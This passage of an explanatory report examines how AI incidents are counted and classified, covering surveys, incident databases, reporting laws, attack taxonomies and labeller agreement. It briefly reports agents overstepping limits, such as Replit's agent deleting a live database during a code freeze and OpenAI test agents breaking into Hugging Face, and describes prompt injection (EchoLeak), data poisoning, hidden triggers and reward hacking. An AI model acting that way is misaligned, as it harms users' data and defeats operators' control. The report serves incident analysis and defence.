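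The gap on data poisoning is harder to explain by definitions alone. Only two of the 139 people (1.4%) in the 2022 survey described it. Some of the rise may be real, since companies have put many more models to use. A head of security also hears of more events than a single engineer does. But most of the "yes" answers in 2022 described something else or were too vague to classify, and readers can't check a headline percentage in the same way.

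*Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026), an academic survey, asked participants whether they had encountered a security issue related to machine learning during a project. The question was broad enough that an ordinary stolen password could count.

*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) reports a consultation with 42 AI risk and safety professionals from nine sectors, held between January and April 2026, and a subsequent questionnaire answered by 44 people. Because 29 people took part in both, there were 57 participants in total. The questions covered how participants stayed informed about incidents and whether they would use the paper's proposed methods. The answers do not show how often incidents occur. Participants in the consultation heard about the project before giving their opinion, which may have made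 them more favourable to it.

### How news becomes a database entry

Incident databases collect events instead of opinions. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, compare the definitions and methods of three public ones:

| Database | What it counts | Where its material comes from |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Alleged harm or near harm in which an AI system is implicated | Public submissions |
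| OECD AI Incidents Monitor | Harms on the OECD's list, with possible harms as "hazards" | News media |
| AIAAIC Repository | Public events that cause or could cause harm | Includes public submissions |

Journalists, users and researchers send material to the AI Incident Database, according to *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025). A public leaderboard of contributors encourages them to send more. In March 2026 the database held 5,499 reports on 1,366 incidents, or about four reports per incident. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026) takes both counts from a tracker at MIT.

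Editors decide by hand whether a new report belongs to an incident already in the database. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (Russo, Orlando and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a robot that punctured a can of bear repellent in an Amazon warehouse in New Jersey. One headline said that 54 workers had been treated, another that 24 had gone to hospital. Both figures were right, but someone comparing only the headlines might have recorded two accidents. Russo and colleagues built a program that compares the text of a new report with existing incidents and lists the most likely matches for the editors.

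After merging duplicate reports, editors still have to decide how to count similar events. They can file a later one as a "variant" of the original incident. If a bank's new model wrongly refuses 500 people, that could be one incident, one incident with 499 variants, or 500 incidents. Sidhu and colleagues list this as an unresolved question.

The OECD's monitor also picks up articles that describe no single event. OECD's *AI-Driven Cyberattacks and Data Breaches Highlight Security Gaps* (2026) is an entry about a survey by the security company Bitdefender, with a summary written by AI. OECD's *AI Drives Majority of Global Security Breaches in 2026* (2026) is a similar entry about a survey by Gigamon. Citing such an entry to confirm the survey it describes counts the same evidence twice.

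Incident collections differ in size partly because their rules for inclusion differ. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of what companies disclose to investors, uses 1,901 AI incidents, over 500 more than the AI Incident Database held in March. Weaknesses that have not yet caused an incident get far less attention. The AI Vulnerability Database collects weaknesses in models and data, but Krawczyk and colleagues found only 40 vulnerabilities and ten reports on its public site.

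### More reports from fewer failures

The number of reports in a database is roughly

(decisions made) × (failure rate) × (chance that a failure becomes public) × (reports per public failure)

Only the second factor describes how well the systems work. Here is an example with invented numbers for lenders that use machine learning:

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 1,000,000 | 2,000,000 |
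| Failures per 1,000 decisions | 1 | 0.4 |
| Failures | 1,000 | 800 |
| Chance that a failure becomes public | 1% | 2% |
| Incidents in the database | 10 | 16 |
| Reports per incident | 2 | 4 |
| Reports in the database | 20 | 64 |

The lenders made fewer mistakes in the second year, even though they made twice as many decisions. But the database shows 60% more incidents and more than three times as many reports, because journalists had become interested in the subject.

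*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) catalogues incidents in which an AI agent took a harmful action or served an attacker's goal. The number that met its criteria rose from 63 in 2025 to 136 in the first ten months of 2026. Incidents without an attacker accounted for most of the increase, rising from 13 to 77. Agents may have become less reliable, but companies have probably also given them more work and more access. The catalogue doesn't record how many tasks agents completed without trouble, so it can't show whether the failure rate rose.

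### Checking whether the reports are right

Wang and colleagues compared each of their 253 records with the most detailed source they could find, such as a company's own account. They corrected 76, usually changing a number, a date or the name of a model. Two records conflicted with their sources altogether. In one, according to a headline, an AI agent had deleted the finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster investigated and blamed human error.

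Incident databases often can't show why a failure happened. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) point out in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* that contributions to the existing databases are voluntary, so they usually lack sensitive material such as an agent's written reasoning. An investigator would need that material to find out why a prompt injection worked.

Wang's team instead rebuilt incidents offline and tested the causes that the reports gave. In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a customer's live database during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change anything. The report attributed the deletion to development work and the live site sharing one database. The researchers built two versions of the situation, one with a shared database and one in which the agent's tests used a temporary database. Current models wiped the live records in about half the sessions with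 the shared database and in none of the 15 with the temporary one.

Across 108 such reconstructions, five models repeated the reported mistake in 18% to 33% of sessions, but in at most 1% when the blamed cause was absent. The team says it reproduced the reported harm in 89% of cases, but the five models reproduced only 57 of the 108 in the main runs. Another 39 worked later, either with older and weaker models or after the researchers had changed the set-up, for example by adding a product detail missing from the report. A successful reconstruction shows that the stated cause can produce the harm, though the original failure could still have had another cause.

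### Were half of all failures silent?

People can report only the failures they notice. In *Evaluation Blindness*, Bajaj (2026) tried to estimate how many failures escape monitoring. Bajaj collected 36 incidents from public sources such as court documents, regulators' files and company reports, and labelled each by how people discovered it. A failure was "immediate" if an alert went off within minutes, "delayed" if someone found it within hours or days, and "silent" if it came to light only through an audit, a user's complaint or a manual review, weeks to months later. Nineteen of the 36 (53%) were silent.

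Five of those 19 were silent by definition, because they were failures in the monitoring itself, which Bajaj treats as undetectable by that monitoring. Without that category, the share is 14 of 31, or 45%. The time limits are also loose. Bajaj's examples of silent failures include a 2023 change in GPT-4's behaviour that developers spotted after about a week.

Bajaj labelled the incidents alone. A second engineer classified 20 of them by type of failure and agreed with Bajaj on all 20, but did not check which ones were silent, so the agreement does not support the 53% figure. Bajaj also made up 14 composite cases from anonymised company experience and argues that the result is robust because the share is 52% with them included, but cases Bajaj composed can't confirm Bajaj's own count.

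At least one of the 36 incidents doesn't belong in the set because it didn't involve machine learning. The UK Post Office's Horizon system, which was conventional accounting software, produced false shortfalls in branch accounts, and more than 700 people who ran branches were wrongly prosecuted. Removing this case hardly changes the percentage, but its inclusion suggests that the selection rule was loose.

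Even if the 36 cases had been a random sample, the true share of silent failures could be anywhere from about 37% to 68%. The sample was not random. It probably contains too few failures that set off an alert, because a crash that engineers fix in ten minutes rarely reaches a court, and it can't include failures that nobody ever discovers. The true share could therefore be much lower or much higher than 53%.

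A company's internal records avoid part of this problem because they include minor faults. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative-AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Anthropic's accounts of its faults fit that pattern, since users complained before its tests found the causes. But internal records still omit faults that neither people nor monitors notice.

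### Which failures reach the press

Attacks often become public because researchers demonstrate them. The catalogue by Wang and colleagues lists 89 attacks that researchers demonstrated on products, 76 of them prompt injections. Of 72 incidents that caused harm in real use, only two were prompt injections, and 62 involved no attacker.

This is decent evidence that careless agents do more visible damage than attackers. It is weaker evidence about total damage, because attacks can be harder to notice. The most common harm among the 72 was lost data, and the owner of a deleted database soon finds out. A successful injection may copy a file and leave the original in place, so the victim sees nothing unusual. Companies that do discover an attack may also not report it.

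Reproducibility failures seldom make the news because a journalist would need two answers to the same request, and most people receive only one. The exceptions tend to be popular products such as ChatGPT, whose users can compare answers. Wang's team sorted incidents by nine root causes, none of which is variation between identical runs. If an agent deletes a database on one run in twenty, the catalogue would record the deletion but not the 19 runs that went well.

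Opaque decisions usually come to public attention because of some other harm. The Dutch childcare-benefits model became a scandal because thousands of families lost money, and Eric Loomis could challenge his secret score because he was appealing a prison sentence. Such cases would normally appear in a database under discrimination or wrongful treatment. A customer who never learns why a bank refused her has no comparable story for a newspaper to report.

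### Duties to report

A legal duty to report could reveal failures that companies would rather not publicise. Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires reports of serious incidents. Sidhu and colleagues list these as death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. Reports are due within two days for disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days for a death and 15 days for other incidents.

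Article 73's reporting duty concerns high-risk systems. The AI Omnibus postponed the rules for classifying those systems to 2 December 2027, so the duty will probably add little to the evidence on lending before then. After that date, a credit model that unlawfully discriminated could trigger a report. A lawful refusal probably could not, even if a retrained model would reverse it, and neither could an edited form that got someone a loan she then repaid.

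US state laws instead target the developers of the most powerful models. California's SB 53 requires them to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. These incidents include injuries or deaths caused by stolen model weights or by loss of control over a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk. Even if no harm results, developers must also report a model that deceives them to escape their controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and materially increases catastrophic risk.

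New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, adopts California's definition of a safety incident. An earlier version tied safety incidents to critical harm, defined as at least 100 people killed or seriously injured or at least a billion dollars of damage. California's definition would not have covered EchoLeak, the flaw in Microsoft's Copilot, because Microsoft found no affected customers and the model had not deceived its developer.

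Aviation and some other industries also collect reports of near misses, but Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system of that kind for AI. There seems to be demand for better reporting. In *AI Security Priorities* (2026), leaders from industry, government and civil society ranked shared procedures for responding to and reporting AI security incidents third among the most cost-effective priorities.

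Ezell and colleagues want developers to keep activity logs and system documentation that investigators can request after an incident. These records would help establish causes. To calculate a failure rate, authorities would also need to know how often each system was used. Twelve reported wrongful refusals would be alarming at a bank that decided on 100 loans, but not at one that decided on a million and noticed most of its mistakes.

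## How failures are classified

People have to decide which failures are of the same kind before they can count them. For example, if the bank files the edited loan form under fraud, it won't appear in a count of attacks on machine learning.

People classify failures for different purposes, and each purpose requires different information. An engineer repairing the system needs to know the cause. A security team with twenty open problems needs to know how severe each one is, so it can start with the worst. Researchers and regulators who want to count failures need categories that two people would apply the same way. A lawyer trying to establish responsibility needs to know who acted, whether they had permission and who was harmed.

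A classification scheme that suits one purpose can be unsuitable for another. If a software fault garbles a chatbot's answers, the repair is the same whether the user asked for a recipe or a drug dose, but the failure is more severe when the answer concerns a drug dose.

### The Microsoft and Harvard list

Siva Kumar and colleagues, who worked at Microsoft and Harvard, wrote their 2019 list for engineers, security staff, lawyers and policymakers alike. It has 11 intentional failure modes and six unintended ones:

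| Group | Failure modes |
|---|---|
| Intentional, using only normal access (7) | Altered queries, poisoned training data, recovery of private inputs, finding out whether a record was in the training data, copying the model, reprogramming it for another task, adversarial objects in the physical world |
| Intentional, misusing access (4) | A malicious supplier recovering a customer's training data, tampering with a model before download, a hidden trigger, exploiting ordinary software bugs |
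| Unintended (6) | Reward hacking, side effects, distribution shift, natural adversarial examples, common corruptions such as fog or blur, incomplete testing |

In one experiment that Siva Kumar and colleagues cite, researchers poisoned 8% of the data for a model that sets doses of warfarin, a blood thinner, and the dose changed by 75% for half of the patients. The unintended failure modes include reward hacking, in which a system scores well on the reward its designers wrote down without doing what they wanted, and incomplete testing, in which nobody tried the system under realistic conditions. A self-driving car is more likely to have trouble with a stop sign knocked down by the wind than with one that an attacker has altered with stickers.

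The intentional modes are divided by access to help lawyers, since computer-crime laws often depend on whether somebody entered a system without permission. In seven of the 11 modes, the attacker does nothing that an ordinary user couldn't do. The other four are less clear than the summary table suggests. For instance, a malicious supplier's contract with the customer can determine whether the supplier has broken any access rule.

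The team tried out an early version of the list on groups across Microsoft, 23 external partners, standards organisations and governments. Developers and lawyers kept equating the new failures with familiar software attacks such as data theft, so the team revised the text to explain how they differ. Microsoft then gave engineers who build machine-learning systems a guide for identifying threats before release, and gave security staff a standard process for classifying reported weaknesses, with a severity rating for each type. This shows that the list was usable at one large company, but Siva Kumar and colleagues did not measure whether two people would choose the same entry for the same failure.

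The summary table has no entry for irreproducible results or opacity. At the bank, the edited form counts as an altered query, but the reversal between January and April and the unexplained refusal fit no entry. This is because an unintended failure is defined as an unsafe outcome. Either of the bank's two answers might be acceptable alone, and the problem appears only when someone compares them. Similarly, a refusal can be correct but unexplained.

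### Eighteen hazards in a periodic table

A year later, Waller put all three kinds of failure on one page in a presentation at the New York Fed. It arranges 18 hazards in the style of the periodic table, under the headings security, data, models, systems and people. That breadth suits a bank or its supervisor, who needs to know about anything that might make a model unreliable.

The hazards are of different kinds, however. "High dimensionality" is a mathematical property of the data, an adversarial attack is an event, silent failure describes how people find out about a problem, and "skill gaps" concern the staff. The bank's reversal would fit at least two entries, randomness and silent failure. The list still works as a checklist to keep people from forgetting anything, but its entries can't be added up.

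### How NIST and MITRE sort attacks

Vassilev and colleagues, whose 2025 taxonomy for NIST covers only attacks, ask five things about each one:

1. Does the system predict something, like a credit model, or generate text or images?
2. At which stage of the system's life does the attack happen?
3. Which property of the system does the attacker want to violate?
4. What can the attacker do or get access to?
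5. What does the attacker know about the model?

The index to the taxonomy is organized by the third question. Its headings are availability (whether the system works at all), integrity (whether its output is right), privacy, misuse and the supply chain. Each type of attack has a number, and some appear under several headings. Indirect prompt injection, number 015, is listed under availability, integrity and privacy, because one planted sentence could make an assistant useless, slant its answer or cause it to leak a file. But model poisoning has a separate number under each of its headings. Anyone counting attacks with this index therefore has to decide first whether to count methods or goals.

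Vassilev and colleagues explicitly exclude from their taxonomy flaws that cause failures without an attacker, such as inaccuracy. This makes it more precise about attacks than the Microsoft and Harvard list, but it doesn't help an engineer whose model gives different answers to the same question.

MITRE ATLAS, a public knowledge base, describes attacks as sequences of steps. Krawczyk and colleagues describe it as the AI counterpart of ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attacks on conventional software. MITRE, a US non-profit organisation, maintains both. They record tactics (what the attacker wants to achieve at one step), techniques (general ways of achieving it) and procedures (how somebody actually did it). In an attack like EchoLeak, getting data out of the organisation is a tactic, having the assistant write the data into a web address is a technique, and the specific email and web address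 are part of the procedure.

This is useful to defenders because an attack usually needs every step to work. A company that can't stop its assistant from following planted instructions may still be able to stop it from contacting unknown addresses. Krawczyk and colleagues consider ATLAS better suited to daily security work than most other sources because companies can feed it into the tools they already use to track threats.

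### Specific flaws and types of weakness

Security staff use two further catalogues that are easy to confuse. Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) gives a number to a specific flaw in a specific product, often with the affected versions. Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) lists types of mistake, such as the buffer overflow, in which a program writes more data than the reserved memory can hold. Thousands of products could each have their own CVE number for this one type of mistake.

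Spring, Galyardt and colleagues (2020), in *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems*, considered what would happen if flaws in machine learning received CVE numbers. Ordinary bugs fit this system well. TensorFlow, a popular program for building models, already has CVE entries for memory errors, which its developers can fix in a new release.

Image classifiers tend to misread crafted pictures because of the way people train them, so nearly all of them have this flaw and no corrected version exists. Giving each affected model its own vulnerability number would produce an endless series of nearly identical entries, while a single number for all of them could never be closed. A catalogue of weakness types suits the problem better because it describes a recurring mistake without implying that a corrected version will follow. Spring and colleagues distinguish a fix, which removes the vulnerable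 code or retires the system, from a mitigation, which only makes the flaw harder to exploit or less harmful. Most of what an operator can do about crafted inputs is mitigation.

EchoLeak could have its own CVE number because it was a particular way to attack one product, and Microsoft could block it. Language models in general remained susceptible to planted instructions.

A good argument for giving CVE numbers to general weaknesses anyway is that companies pay attention to them. Spring and colleagues observe that security teams largely work through lists of CVE entries. In US rules that tell civilian federal agencies to patch "known" vulnerabilities, the word usually refers to flaws in a national database, which accepts only those with a CVE number. No one may therefore be responsible for fixing a weakness that appears only in a catalogue of types. MD5, an outdated method of computing digital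 fingerprints, set a precedent by receiving a CVE number for a weakness in the method itself. But people could replace MD5 with a better method, and no comparable replacement exists for trained models.

Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues (2024), in *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready*, combine the two levels in a reporting form based on interviews with 12 experts. The form describes the vulnerability and the incident in separate, linked parts, because one vulnerability can lead to many incidents and one incident can involve several vulnerabilities. ETSI, a European standards body, has chosen it as the basis for a reporting standard. Some early readers found the form bureaucratic and objected that it asks for information a reporter may not have or may not want to share outside the company.

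### Labels for harm, cause and risk

Catalogues of weaknesses describe what could go wrong. The AI Incident Database offers several optional sets of labels for events that have happened. A different group designed each set.

The CSET labels, from a research centre at Georgetown University, describe harm. The definition on the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts* page requires someone or something that suffered, a harmful event or issue, an AI system, and a direct link between the system and the harm. The labels separate tangible harm, such as an injury or a financial loss, from intangible harm, which people usually can't observe directly. For the first edition of these labels, the database shows 41 incidents that caused harm, 15 near misses and 44 in which the labellers couldn't tell.

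The GMF labels (for goals, methods and failures) describe causes. A labeller records what the system was for, which technology it used and what probably went wrong technically, and marks each entry as known or potential. In a first trial on 41 incidents, *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents* (2022) classed 51% of the entries as potential, so a chart of causes based on these labels would be about half informed guesswork. The trial also found an average of 3.78 technical causes per incident.

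*Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) reports that of more than 750 incidents, 214 had CSET labels and 188 had GMF labels. The paper says GMF fits badly when the technology worked as designed, such as when somebody makes a convincing fake video of a politician. It also describes incidents without clear limits. In the Dutch childcare-benefits scandal, it isn't clear when the discriminatory model came into use or when the harm to families ended, and an editor could record one incident or one for every family.

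The third set of labels, from MIT, records whether a human or an AI system was the main cause, whether the outcome was intentional, whether the incident happened before or after deployment, and which of seven risk domains it belongs to. A program assigns these labels, so coverage is much better. The AI Incident Database's *MIT* page shows intent labels for 988 incidents, of which 560 are unintentional, 416 intentional and 12 neither.

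MIT divides its domains into subdomains, one of which is lack of transparency. The domain for system failures contains 261 incidents, and 253 incidents carry its label for lack of capability or robustness. If the labels are consistent, at most eight incidents are left for the domain's other four subdomains combined, including lack of transparency. This doesn't mean that opaque decisions are rare, because each incident gets only one subdomain, and an opaque model that treats foreign nationals unfairly will probably be filed under discrimination. Irreproducible results have no subdomain of their own and would have to go under lack of robustness.

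Some disputes are about whether an event belongs in a database at all. *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025) objects to an entry in the AIAAIC Repository about smog from gas turbines at an xAI data centre, because no AI system's output caused the smog. The objection is right if the purpose is to count failures of AI systems, but someone studying the AI industry's environmental impact would want to keep the entry.

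### What the Agent Incident Registry adds

These labels were designed before companies gave language models access to email, files and payments, and they mostly don't record what an agent was allowed to do. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) presents a catalogue of 487 records with fields for these permissions. Each record has a source and a supporting quotation, and fields are marked "unknown" where the source doesn't give the answer.

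One field records who took the decisive step. Either the agent acted, or it was only the target of an attack, or a person acted on its advice, or somebody merely got it to produce a response. Others record how independently the agent worked, which part of the system was involved, what set off the event and which safeguards were in place. A further field records whether anyone suffered a real consequence, and this is kept apart from how the event became public:

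| How the event became public | Records | Real harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack in actual use | 110 | 92 |
| Failure without an attacker | 92 | 87 |
| A flaw or threat disclosed responsibly | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |

Of the 487 records, 184 (38%) involve real harm, but this percentage depends on how much researchers publish. If they had published twice as many disclosures and demonstrations, with the same small share involving harm, the figure would have been 189 of 772 (24%) with no change in how agents behave. Kumar and colleagues therefore warn against using the registry to estimate failure rates or compare suppliers.

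The fields are also no more reliable than the public sources behind them. For 390 of the 487 records, the sources don't show how the safeguards performed, and the field for the agent's access to tools is unknown in every record. Kumar and colleagues work for a company that sells security products for agents, which they disclose as a conflict of interest. The registry also excludes conventional models used to decide eligibility, so the bank's loan model could not appear in it.

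### Would two people choose the same label?

Simple percentages can make agreement between labellers look better than it is. Suppose two people sort 100 incidents into attacks and other failures, and each of them calls ten incidents attacks. They agree on 84 of the 100. But if they had handed out the same labels at random, they would have agreed on about 82, because most incidents get the label "other" from both. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

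κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here kappa is (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.11. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. When the labels have an order, as severity ratings do, a weighted version counts large disagreements more heavily. Quadratic weighting squares the distance between the two ratings, so a disagreement between 1 and 4 counts nine times as much as one between 2 and 3.

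Bieringer and colleagues used another measure, the Jaccard index, because their labellers could attach any number of tags. The index divides the number of tags that two people both used by the number that at least one of them used. If they share five tags out of seven, the index is 0.71.

| What people labelled | Sample | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Root cause of a fault in an AI service | 31 incidents | Kappa 0.89 |
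| All fields of the security-incident form | 5 incidents, three people | Jaccard index 0.71 |
| Risk level under the EU's AI Act | 10 incidents, two people | Weighted kappa 0.56 |
| Severity of ten kinds of harm | 10 incidents, two people | Weighted kappa 0.31 |

The first row comes from *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025), a study of 156 faults in services that run AI models. Its labellers had only four categories (infrastructure, model configuration, inference engine and operations) and a rulebook they had revised after a pilot. The last two rows come from MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), whose reviewers had to judge harm using only what the public reports contained. Labellers of the security-incident form also disagreed most about harm, partly because two of the three had much less background in classifying harm.

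The samples are tiny and the measures differ, so the order of the rows means little. Still, it makes sense that people agree more readily on which component broke than on how bad the result was, because severity depends on values as well as facts. Paeth and colleagues found that better definitions and examples reduced the variation between labellers of harm but didn't remove it, partly because labellers draw on their own cultural and personal experience.

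Kumar and colleagues don't report how often their labelers agreed. One person assigned or settled the original labels, and a second checked all 487 records but could see the first person's choices. This check can catch slips, but it can't show what the second person would have chosen independently. The researchers did mark 113 records in which the agent's role was debatable. The share of agent actions that caused real harm ranges from 27% to 42%, depending on how those cases are settled.

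MIT also tested whether language models could do the labelling, by comparing eight models' labels with those its two reviewers settled on after discussion. For risk levels under the AI Act, half of the models agreed with the reviewers less than would be expected by chance. After MIT clarified the instructions, Claude Opus 4.6's agreement with the reviewers' labels matched or exceeded the agreement between the two reviewers on all five sets of labels. This result may be too favourable, because MIT tested the new instructions on the same ten incidents it had used to write them. It plans a larger study. The models' labels were also not fully reproducible. Over three runs on the same incident, Opus 4.6 was consistent 94% of the time on average and Claude Haiku 4.5 only 69%. In the security-incident study, ChatGPT's agreement with the human labellers was about 0.55 on the Jaccard index, well below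 the labellers' agreement with each other.

Even when failures are labelled consistently, people can disagree about which deserve the most attention. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, published in August 2026, compared an expert ranking of risks with a ranking based on recorded incidents. (OWASP is a group best known for its lists of security risks in web applications.) Prompt injection ranked first with the experts but twelfth by incidents, while misinformation ranked thirteenth with the experts and second by incidents. The weighted kappa between the two rankings was 0.20, with a 90% interval from −0.16 to 0.57, so the agreement could be no better than chance. The experts may be thinking of what an attack could do, while the incident ranking can only reflect what somebody noticed and recorded. Both rankings could be valid, but a security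 team would set very different priorities depending on which one it used.

### Two events under seven schemes

The schemes differ widely in how they classify EchoLeak and the 2025 routing bug at Anthropic, which sent some short requests to the wrong servers. Kumar and colleagues' label for EchoLeak comes from their own registry. The other labels in the table come from applying each scheme's published definitions, and some are debatable.

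| Scheme | EchoLeak | Anthropic's routing bug |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Harvard list | Intentional, closest to an altered query | Unintended, closest to incomplete testing |
| NIST taxonomy | Indirect prompt injection, violating privacy | Outside its scope |
| Security-incident form | A vulnerability, but no incident without harm | Not a security incident, as nobody attacked |
| CSET labels | Potential harm | Harm only if a user's loss can be shown |
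| MIT labels | Intentional, human cause, security or privacy | Unintentional, lack of robustness |
| Agent Incident Registry | Demonstrated, no real harm | Probably outside its scope |
| Causes of service faults | No suitable category | Infrastructure or operations |

The schemes differ mainly on whether to count EchoLeak at all, so two labellers with the same facts could reach different totals. The NIST taxonomy classifies methods of attack, so a demonstration is enough. The security-incident form and the CSET labels require harm before an event counts as an incident or a harm event, and there is no evidence that EchoLeak harmed any customer.

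EchoLeak is also hard to place in the Microsoft and Harvard list. The list classes altered queries as attacks on integrity that break no access rule, but the planted email left the user's own query unaltered. Although sending an email requires no special permission, EchoLeak let the sender obtain private files, and a lawyer would probably consider that more important than how the instructions arrived.

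The schemes all classify the routing bug as a failure without an attacker, but they differ in what else they take into account. MIT's label puts the bug in the same group as a self-driving car that misreads a sign, which gives an engineer almost no help with the repair. The scheme for service faults at least narrows the source to the infrastructure or the way people operated it. But it doesn't cover severity, so a bug that ruined somebody's work would get the same label as one that nobody noticed. Anthropic would have needed one scheme to send the problem to the right team and another to decide how urgently to fix it.

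Each of these events is clearly either an intentional or an unintended failure. In July 2026, however, agents that OpenAI was running in a security test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. This event fits both categories, because it was an attack on Hugging Face and also a case of a system doing something that OpenAI, its operator, had not intended.

MIT's labels come closer to handling such cases because they record who or what caused the outcome separately from whether it was intentional. But they define an intentional outcome as the expected result of pursuing a goal, without specifying whose goal. CSET's *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* makes intent an even more basic division, sorting six ways AI causes harm into three intentional ones, including attacks on AI systems, and three unintentional ones, including AI failures. An AI failure that takes the form of an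 attack would need a label from each group.
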